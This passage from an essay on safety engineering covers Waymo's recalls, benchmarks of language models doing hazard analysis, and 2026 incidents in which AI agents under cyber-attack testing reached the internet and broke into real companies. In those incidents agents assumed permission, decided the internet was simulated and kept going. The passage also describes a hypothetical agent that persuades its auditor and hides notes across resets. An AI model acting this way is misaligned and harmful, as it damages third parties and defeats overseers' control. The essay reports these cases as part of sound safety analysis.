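The Atlanta dates come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). They should have raised a doubt early, because a defect that first appeared in an August release can't explain a violation in May. Engineers testing a fix naturally check whether the cause they found is gone, but a safety engineer also has to check whether the hazard is gone, which means counting every time a car passes a stopped school bus, whatever the reason.

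In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, in wording quoted by Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

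The two statements are compatible if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. NHTSA's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because most violations could fall after the fix even if the rate per bus had dropped sharply. The period after the fix was much longer, and more people were watching for violations. A proper comparison would divide violations by encounters in each period.

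Waymo's reply is fairly strong evidence that its later changes helped. Excluding the summer holidays, there were some 20 school weeks between March and November, and at the old rate Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in that time. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the authorities to act on it, and the first event in Waymo's own filing led to no citation. If Waymo's count of passed buses has also fallen to zero, that would be better evidence. NHTSA is trying to find out whether the recall's fix was enough, and improvements that came after the recall don't show that.

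### Where and when the cars may drive

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In effect, it was asking Waymo to narrow the cars' operational design domain until they could handle school buses. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

Waymo had a reasonable case against stopping its cars completely for eight hours a day. When they are off the road, people drive instead, and by Waymo's figures each million miles that shifts to human drivers in Austin leads to about 2.7 more injury crashes. Human drivers pass school buses too, and five other vehicles drove past the same bus on 12 January. But Waymo had other options. It could have routed cars away from streets with bus stops at those hours, or made them wait at every stopped school bus until it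 drove off. An operational design domain can exclude a situation as well as a place or a time of day.

Peña told a Senate committee that the car in the Santa Monica crash had responded faster than Waymo's model of an attentive human driver would have (CBS News, *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*). NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a primary school at drop-off time. Peña could be right about the response and the car could still have been driving too fast, since a quick reaction at 17 mph doesn't show that 17 mph was a suitable speed there.

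Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones after the company extended their domain to freeways. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and one of its software directors mentioned at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The following April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone in some cases and had given priority to avoiding another freeway hazard in others.

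Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The fix seemed to work for more than four months. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Nobody had been hurt, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the department acted because the incidents came after earlier corrective action. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

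On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports. The same day, after a collision, it filed a recall over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In May, it had issued a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

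Waymo's driving record can't settle the freeway question, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Four quiet months were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the rule of three assumes independent events. But seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, and three did at one closure in November. If one car misreads a layout of cones, the next car with the same software probably will too. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of different closures the cars have handled, which is much smaller than the number of cars or miles.

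### Waymo's safety case

Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each release, by testing the new software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operations. Waymo then explains why the process and the evidence are adequate in a safety case, a structured argument like the one SMIRK's developers wrote. It later uses crash statistics to check whether the process gave the right answer. Waymo states that the comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety.

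This is a sound way to use the statistics. Waymo also tests its software against a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the road, a more demanding standard than the average driver. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The research is Waymo's own and relies on simulation, but it addresses fatal crashes, for which the company hasn't yet driven enough miles to judge its record.

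Waymo's driving record doesn't show what able engineers achieve without specialised safety skills. Waymo has very able engineers and an enormous amount of data, but it also uses FMEA, fault trees and STPA, has a committee that reviews events in the field, and has a safety board that can order a recall. The record alone doesn't show how much of the low injury rate is due to general ability and how much to safety engineering.

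The school bus and construction zone cases show that all of this together can still miss a hazard, or find it and fix only part of it. More driving data helped Waymo notice the bus problem, and its engineers could change the software within weeks. They had more trouble working out what else could cause the same hazard and whether it was gone.

Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still ordered a recall, although no collision had occurred. That was the right decision even if people do it more often than Waymo's cars do, because, as at Cruise, a whole fleet shared the defect. Waiting for a school bus also delays a robotaxi by only a minute or so.

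## Experiments with AI models as hazard analysts

Experiments with AI models can separate the effects of general ability from those of safety methods better than Waymo's record does. A researcher can give a model a hazard analysis without the support of a safety department and compare the result with specialists' work. Language models write good code, solve hard technical problems and are trained on more engineering text than any person could read. If general technical ability were enough, they should do hazard analysis well.

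### Three thousand cases of one malfunction

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *SAFARI*. The test covers the HARA, in which car engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability to determine its ASIL. The 3,000 cases come from real car projects, where certified safety engineers had rated them in workshops. Every case involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the cases differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and who is nearby.

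Nine models worked through 1,000 of the cases, with three similar solved cases as examples for each. They had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk before rating the event.

Another AI model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the experts' versions. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores correlated closely with those of certified engineers. All nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk when they answered without writing out their reasoning. But no model scored above 0.200 (about 1.8 on the judge's original five-point scale) for describing the chain of events that leads to the harm.

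The ratings went badly too. The main measure for them is macro-F1, which starts from two figures for each grade. For ASIL C, precision is the share of the model's C grades that the experts also graded C, and recall is the share of the experts' C grades that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 events are QM and the rest are spread over A, B and C. A model that labels every event QM is 60% accurate. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM but zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.19.

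GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and assigned the right grade 41.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few crude rules for comparison. For severity, the rules assign the top class if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise go by the difference in speed. For controllability, they assign one of only two classes, depending on whether there is a driver and how close the other road user is.

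| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Crude rules | Model set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | None |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The 18 set-ups are the nine models, each with two styles of prompt. A two-way rule beats most of the set-ups on controllability, the rating that depends on what a driver could still do. That fits Siddique's view that judgement is harder to learn from reading than standards are.

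### Writing out the reasoning

The second style of prompt required the models to write out their causal reasoning before answering. This often improves a model's work on technical problems. Here it improved the estimates of how long a car can tolerate the fault before it becomes dangerous, but made most of the other results worse.

The most serious change was in how often the models wrongly graded an event QM when the experts had graded it ASIL A, B or C. This happened 14.9% of the time without written reasoning and 41.0% of the time with it. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Grading an event too high makes the company spend money on unnecessary precautions, but wrongly grading it QM exempts it from the standard's stricter requirements, and later steps give people little reason to look at it again.

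Controllability is a likely cause, because the scores for it fell sharply, to 0.082 or lower, when the models wrote out their reasoning. Under the sum rule for ASILs, rating an event C1 instead of C3 lowers the total by two, which is enough to turn ASIL B into QM. A model whose reasoning wrongly concludes that the driver will brake in time could make this mistake repeatedly.

Accuracy alone hides the problem. At least six of the nine models chose the right ASIL more often with written reasoning than without it. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 24% to 53%, the highest accuracy in the test. Because the data are skewed towards QM, a model that answers QM more often tends to be right more often, while also missing more of the events that matter. A company that chose its tool by accuracy could therefore easily choose the more dangerous set-up.

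### Safety or convention?

A low score in SAFARI means a model disagreed with the experts, which is evidence of bad safety judgement only if the experts were right. Wu and colleagues had two safety engineers review each case independently. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the labels and passed the rest to a senior colleague. But they had first trained together on the definitions and difficult examples, and they were reviewing existing labels instead of rating the events afresh. Their agreement shows that the labels follow a shared practice, but nobody checked the labels against crashes or tests with drivers.

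In one published case, a car slowing down at 40 km/h produces unwanted drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1, which gives ASIL B, while the model rated it C3, which gives ASIL D. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 9 metres to stop, so the driver has about 2.2 seconds to react, minus any time lost to the unwanted force. A driver whose foot is already on the brake would probably avoid a collision. But C1 means that at least 99% of drivers would, and the experts seem to have judged this rather than measured it. The model may well have been too cautious, though I wouldn't call its answer unsafe.

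The low scores for the chain of events are also partly suspect. In another published case, the experts' text has the car on a downhill road, and Wu and colleagues fault the model for leaving out such context, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.197, almost the same as the 0.200 scored by GPT-5.5, a much larger and more capable model. The scores may be so close because details missing from the scenarios limited both models.

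The false QM grades are harder to attribute to convention. Convention might settle whether an event is graded A or B, but a QM grade means the event gets no special attention at all. The models also gave false QM grades far more often when the prompt changed, even though the events and labels stayed the same.

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these nine, and the scores will probably rise. Companies could also train models on the convention directly, since SAFARI includes 1,600 training cases and each model saw only three of them at a time. A model trained on all of them might closely match the experts' ratings, including any that are wrong. The test covers only one malfunction, so it doesn't show how models would rate a failed brake or a camera error.

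### Finding hazards in other industries

Models have also been tested on finding hazards, not just rating them. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, draw up HAZOP worksheets from the same piping diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's version, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the 37% rate only about 13 of them would have been valid.

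The models also proposed mainly procedural safeguards, the kind that safety engineers put last in their order of preference.

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six consumer products, such as fire extinguishers and window blinds, and had product safety professionals judge the answers. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming ways for a product to fail and ways to reduce the risk, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. The study dates from 2023 and used a model that is now very old, but its results resemble SAFARI's, in which models identified the people at risk well but rated the risk badly.

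Most early studies of AI models doing STPA and HARA concluded that people had to stay involved. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They judged it too unreliable to work alone, but thought that with careful design it might outperform human experts. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of a HARA as they could and still called expert review crucial. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's STPA work.

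The most favourable result comes from Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA marked 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

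The scenarios don't support the 98% figure. The prompt included some hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards like these. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. Another scenario, that structural failure of a wing results in loss of airframe integrity, is true but gives an engineer almost no information. The 78% figure is more believable, though the example comes from a public handbook that may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

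In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards for less than $2, and they merged these into 50 with its help. They say they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated some of them, such as sending people onto trails in dangerous conditions. This is a benefit for a team that would otherwise do no hazard analysis. But 1,159 entries are no better evidence of coverage than the 436 actions from the fertiliser plant's HAZOP, and somebody has to check that no important hazard is lost in the merging.

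AI models may be particularly weak at spotting combinations of small problems. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models sets of sensor readings. They were almost perfect at spotting a reading above its limit, but gave no early warning when several readings were high at once and each was still within its limit. This is a small study by one author, with old models such as GPT-4o, and reasonable engineers could disagree about when a warning is due. The possible weakness still matters because accidents such as the one in Tempe came from parts that each looked acceptable.

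### The choice of model and instructions

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared models from five vendors on emergency braking, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. For every command in the control structure, their software creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why the type doesn't apply.

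Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o produced 45. The software can't skip a slot, but the model still determines which controllers and commands are included, and it can mark a slot as not applicable. No human expert checked either list, so the longer one isn't necessarily better. But a company using only GPT-4o couldn't tell from its output that another model would have listed about four times as many.

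Repeating the analysis wouldn't reveal the gap either. Tetteh and colleagues reran four of the models with different random seeds, and the number of entries usually varied by 12% or less. An engineer who saw such similar counts might conclude that the analysis was complete, when the model could be missing the same things on every run.

They also tested how much the instructions matter, with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented standards or skipped types of unsafe control action. They scored the answers from 0 to 2:

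| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 |
| 21 rules specific to this kind of safety analysis | 1.85 |

This suggests that specialised knowledge helps even a capable model, at least when somebody else supplies it. The size of the effect is less certain, because the rules forbid many of the mistakes the requests were meant to provoke, and the same team wrote the scoring guide. Defenders of the general-ability argument could also reply that 21 rules fit on a few pages, so the specialised part can't be very large.

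### How well people do

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet, but there is little evidence of how well people do. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran one of the few controlled comparisons, with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven each used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision). They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

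| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, doesn't measure coverage, because its denominator is what the students reported rather than the hazards that the systems had. The three shares also add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. If so, three methods that each found everything would score only 33% each. The column shows that students wrote nearly twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees. The second column is better evidence that they also found more kinds of requirements.

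Each average comes from only three group reports, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The results are still useful evidence against the general-ability argument, because the same people found noticeably different things depending on the method. They don't show how much using a method helps compared with using none, because every group used one.

Experts also miss things and disagree. In the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, GPT-4o compared 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the *STPA Handbook* and flagged several links missing from the handbook. For instance, the handbook doesn't link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury to a bystander. The model also suggested links that the handbook didn't support, but a reviewer can dismiss those quickly.

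For ratings, the 90% agreement in SAFARI gives a rough idea. If two engineers agreed 90% of the time on severity, exposure and controllability separately, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of cases. They would agree on the ASIL somewhat more often, because different combinations can give the same grade. Engineers who rated from scratch would presumably agree less. So the best model's 53% was some way below the experts, but the experts are a good deal further from 100% than the word "benchmark" might suggest.

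### When the AI writes the first draft

In practice, companies are more likely to have a model draft the analysis and an engineer review it than to let the model work alone. Siddique argues that this arrangement can be worse than having no AI at all, because the draft narrows what the engineer thinks about. His model gives a number to each of four effects:

| Effect on the reviewer | What remains |
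|---|---|
| The draft sets the terms, and other kinds of failure become harder to think of | 80% |
| Most of the effort goes into checking the draft, not looking for gaps | 30% |
| The engineer drops some findings because the AI didn't have them | 70% |
| Managers cut the time because the draft took minutes | 60% |

Multiplied together, these leave about 10% of the engineer's normal ability to find what the draft missed. Siddique assumes that the engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI alone 65%. The reviewer then finds 0.1008 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, of the hazards that the AI missed, and together they find

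0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68%.

That is 17 percentage points worse than the engineer alone. To break even, an AI that finds a share q of the hazards has to satisfy

q + (1 − q) × 0.0857 = 0.85,

which gives q = 0.7643 ÷ 0.9143 ≈ 0.84. Siddique prints 0.74, but that doesn't follow from his own formula. With an AI at 0.74, the pair would find only about 76% of the hazards. The correction makes his warning stronger, because the AI has to be almost as good as the unaided engineer before the arrangement stops doing harm.

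All these percentages are illustrative, as Siddique says, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The result depends heavily on them. If the four effects left 95%, 70%, 95% and 90%, the break-even point would fall to about 0.71. The assumption about effort has the largest effect, accounting for 17 of the 27 points lost compared with a reviewer unaffected by the draft. It's also the most doubtful. An engineer who spends 30% of the usual time looking for gaps would probably find more than 30% of the usual number, because the obvious ones come first.

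The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The operator in Tempe also relied too much on a system that usually worked. Neither case involved a hazard analysis, but there is no obvious reason safety engineers would avoid the same mistake.

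### What happens as the AI improves

Siddique compares this arrangement with others. In one, three people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. In another, a person does the analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps. He calculates results only for an AI that finds 65% of the hazards, but his formulas give the rest:

| Hazards the AI finds alone | AI drafts, person reviews | Three people and the AI work separately | Person first, then AI |
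|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 88% | 89% |
| 65% | 68% | 88% | 90% |
| 84% | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% | 92% |

Under today's assumptions, it is better for the person to go first. Once the AI alone finds more than about 91% of the hazards, it is better to let it write the draft. This contradicts Siddique's claim that the result depends entirely on how people use the tool, not on its capability.

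The bottom row also shows a flaw in the model. If the AI found every hazard, a combined list would contain every hazard, yet the formula for separate work still gives 88%. It assumes that people and AI both miss the same 12% of hazards, however good the AI becomes. The last column stops at 92% because the person rejects 30% of the AI's new findings and the person's list partly misleads the AI. A team could avoid most of that loss by having the AI work without seeing the list and by considering each of its findings carefully. Working separately and then combining the results would then beat a reviewed draft at any level of AI ability short of perfection, but it would take more of people's time.

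The harder problem is that nobody knows which row applies, because the first column, the AI's coverage, can't be measured in advance. Agreement with experts doesn't measure it, because a model would score lower for finding a hazard the experts had missed. Comparison with past incidents has a similar bias. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores a model's scenarios by their similarity to voluntary aviation reports. Catastrophes are under-represented in those reports, and a plausible accident that has never happened scores poorly.

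A better test would use designs with serious defects that were discovered only later and could not have appeared in any model's training data. Specialists, able engineers without safety training, and current models would each analyse the designs without knowing about the defects. The test would be expensive, and companies would have to share defects they would rather keep private, but it would compare general ability with specialised skill on hazards known to be real.

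## AI agents that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google were meant to break into fictional companies inside closed practice environments, but some of them got onto the internet and broke into real companies. The incidents show that some very able developers missed a hazard in their own work.

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, an agent must find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The developers switch off the filters that normally block such work to measure what the model can do without them. Because the agent is told to break in and has fewer restraints than a released product, safety depends heavily on isolating the exercise from real systems.

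### The incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had begun looking a week earlier, after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a sealed test. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

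Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Google confirmed incidents of its own in September, which happened in May according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

| Model | What it entered | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Treated them as part of the exercise |
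| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name | Recognised it as real, assumed it was a permitted target, continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's systems, after publishing harmful code that 15 outside systems ran | Concluded that the internet was simulated, continued |
| Anthropic's internal research model | An unrelated company's system | Eventually stopped |
| Meta's Muse Spark | An unnamed company's systems | Not disclosed |
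| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems | Stopped |

One supplier, Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, provided all these tests. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the disclosures to a single underlying issue, so one supplier's mistake affected several developers that might have seemed independent.

### What was supposed to isolate the tests

Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Someone familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the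 internet.

For one exercise, Irregular made up a company name that turned out to match a little-known real domain. It normally checks for such overlaps, but its initial review missed this one. When some agents couldn't reach the fictional company, they found the real one.

None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the agents could attack. The claim that there was no internet access made things worse, because an agent that found a working connection had to conclude that either the prompt was wrong or the internet was fake. Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was fake, and even took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that it was staged. If the prompt had not mentioned the connection, the same evidence would have been easier to interpret correctly.

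### What the companies concluded and changed

In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It was cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped on its own. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its judgement about the cause, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit its task, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete the task.

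To test these explanations, Anthropic's researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. When the researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. The fact that it stopped once is therefore weak grounds for optimism, and the same caution applies to Google's report that Gemini stopped.

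Still, Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It paused the external tests, and before resuming them asked its testing partners to commit to new practices:

- Verify the isolation before every evaluation.
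- Have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State what the agent may and may not do, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full retrospective. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the process. Irregular plans to recheck each environment before every run and to agree the setup with its customers in writing. Irregular gave few details, and one outside critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

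### The test setup as a hazardous system

This analysis is the author's, not the companies', and it uses facts the companies learned only afterwards. A safety engineer would start from the loss, which is damage to people and organisations outside the test. The hazard is that an agent told to attack can reach systems outside the test. That hazard existed in every run with an open connection, although most agents stayed inside the simulation and did no harm.

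This matters for how to look for the problem. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review contained an incident, so a random sample of 1,000 would have included at least one of them with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

Reviewers would have needed to read about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding the incident, and they would have had to recognise it when they saw it. Testing every route out of the environment before the first run could have revealed the open connection without any agent having to misbehave.

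The analyst would then ask what else protected outsiders if the isolation failed:

| Protection | State during Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Open by mistake |
| Limits in the instructions | Missing |
| Filters against misuse | Switched off on purpose |
| Live monitoring that could stop a run | Not in place |
| The model's own training | Worked only partly, and the prompt had misinformed the model |

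Switching off the filters would have been reasonable if the environment had been sealed. The missing limits probably seemed harmless for the same reason. The mistaken belief that the environment was sealed therefore weakened several protections at once, a common-cause failure. Adding more protections that depended on the same belief would have helped very little.

Ordinary faults in the exercise also contributed. In three of Anthropic's four cases, the agent had trouble reaching its intended target. An FMEA would probably list "target offline" with the effect "wasted run" and rate it minor. But the connection was open and the agent kept trying, so the fault led it to look for targets elsewhere.

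The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when its target went offline, and tried seven more times later. Every attempt failed, and it went on to break into outside systems. A robotaxi has a minimal risk condition, such as stopping at the kerb, but this agent had no equivalent. A working command to end the run would have been easy to add.

Engineers wouldn't have time for a full hazard analysis before every evaluation. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and Anthropic's incident runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Engineers could instead analyse each type of environment once, repeat the analysis when something important changed, and use a short checklist before each run.

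### The companies had safeguards and security staff

Both companies were already paying attention to security. Irregular is a security company, and Anthropic had been running a company-wide effort since April to strengthen its defences. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, used its models to look for weaknesses in its test environments, and monitored some high-risk evaluations live.

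The main lessons aren't exclusive to safety engineering either. Security practitioners recommended layered controls as soon as the news broke. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, one summed up the principle as "don't rely on intent, rely on controls". Within about a month, Anthropic had adopted most of the measures the analysis above would suggest.

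This reply is largely right about ability, but it doesn't explain why the measures came after the incidents. Anthropic says its security work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. A practice range of fictional companies looked low-risk because nothing in it was real. Security teams also tend to concentrate on threats to their own organisation, and Irregular notes that tools for protecting third parties from a capable agent are limited. A hazard analysis starts with everyone who could be hurt, which gives the team a reason to consider outsiders. The incidents are therefore evidence mainly against the third step of the general-ability argument, that able people will look for the danger.

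The incidents also suggest that a model's technical capability doesn't determine how carefully it checks whom it might harm. In the January case, none of the model's recorded reasoning questioned whether it had permission, and about 1% mentioned that the target might be an unrelated third party. The internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 but put much more effort into checking whether the internet was real.

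Verifying isolation would not have prevented every incident of that summer:

| Case | Internet access | Would a check before the run have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Open by mistake | Probably |
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the models found an unknown flaw | Probably not |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | No |

The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* draws the same contrast between OpenAI's case and the configuration errors. AISI, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes in its *Incident Report* how agents in one of its own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safeguards. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.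 A test with open internet access needs firm limits on what the agent can do, because there is no barrier between the agent and real systems for engineers to check.

### A proposal to apply STPA to frontier AI

In September 2025, Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had proposed a more systematic search for such hazards. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, publish safety frameworks that mention expert workshops, discussions and forecasting, but Mylius found none that set out a systematic method for identifying hazards.

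His worked example is an agent that does research inside an AI company, with access to its code and the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and it might leak the code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this setup. In it, a weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check the agent's work, a human auditor reviews anything suspicious, and a safety team can shut the agent down.

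Mylius lists six losses and concentrates on one, the loss of intellectual property. From 18 hazards he selects the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. He then examines the commands that pass between the people and programs, and develops four of the unsafe ones into scenarios:

| What goes wrong | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The safety team delays a shutdown | Competitive pressure, and security staff without the authority to insist |
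| A reset fails to erase the agent's memory | A software bug, with nothing to confirm that the reset worked |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the decision |
| The agent keeps information across resets | It hides notes in ordinary files, which the designers assumed it would use only for work |

Only the memory bug is a conventional component failure. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, including organisational and human ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The earlier safety case was a sketch that didn't aim to be exhaustive, the system was hypothetical, and no second team analysed it by another method. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

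The example would not have covered the 2026 incidents, because all six losses are to the AI company, the internet is outside the system boundary, and the analysis excludes testing before deployment. These choices are fair for a demonstration, and Mylius notes that a full analysis could include losses to others. But a company that copied the example for its test environments could follow every step correctly and never consider the organisations its agents might attack.

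### The pilot study and the few weeks of training

Mylius recommends that companies without a structured method try STPA on a small scale. One or two people would take a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and list the unsafe commands and scenarios. They would compare these with the risks the company already knew about and record what the work cost. If the pilot produced useful findings, the company could extend it to other threats.

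Mylius estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. This partly supports the general-ability argument, because it suggests that the method itself is not very hard to learn. But he gives no figure for a machine-learning engineer without a background in system safety. The analyst also depends on colleagues who know the AI system in detail, so the pilot needs both kinds of expertise.

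Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its online services as evidence that a small effort can be worthwhile. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in those services. By Google's account, finding the defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That claim relies on hindsight, and one of the pilot report's two authors, John Thomas, helped write the STPA handbook. A pilot on AI test environments would be a useful next step, especially if the analysts didn't know about the 2026 incidents, though such analysts may now be hard to find.

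### Where methods from physical systems stop fitting

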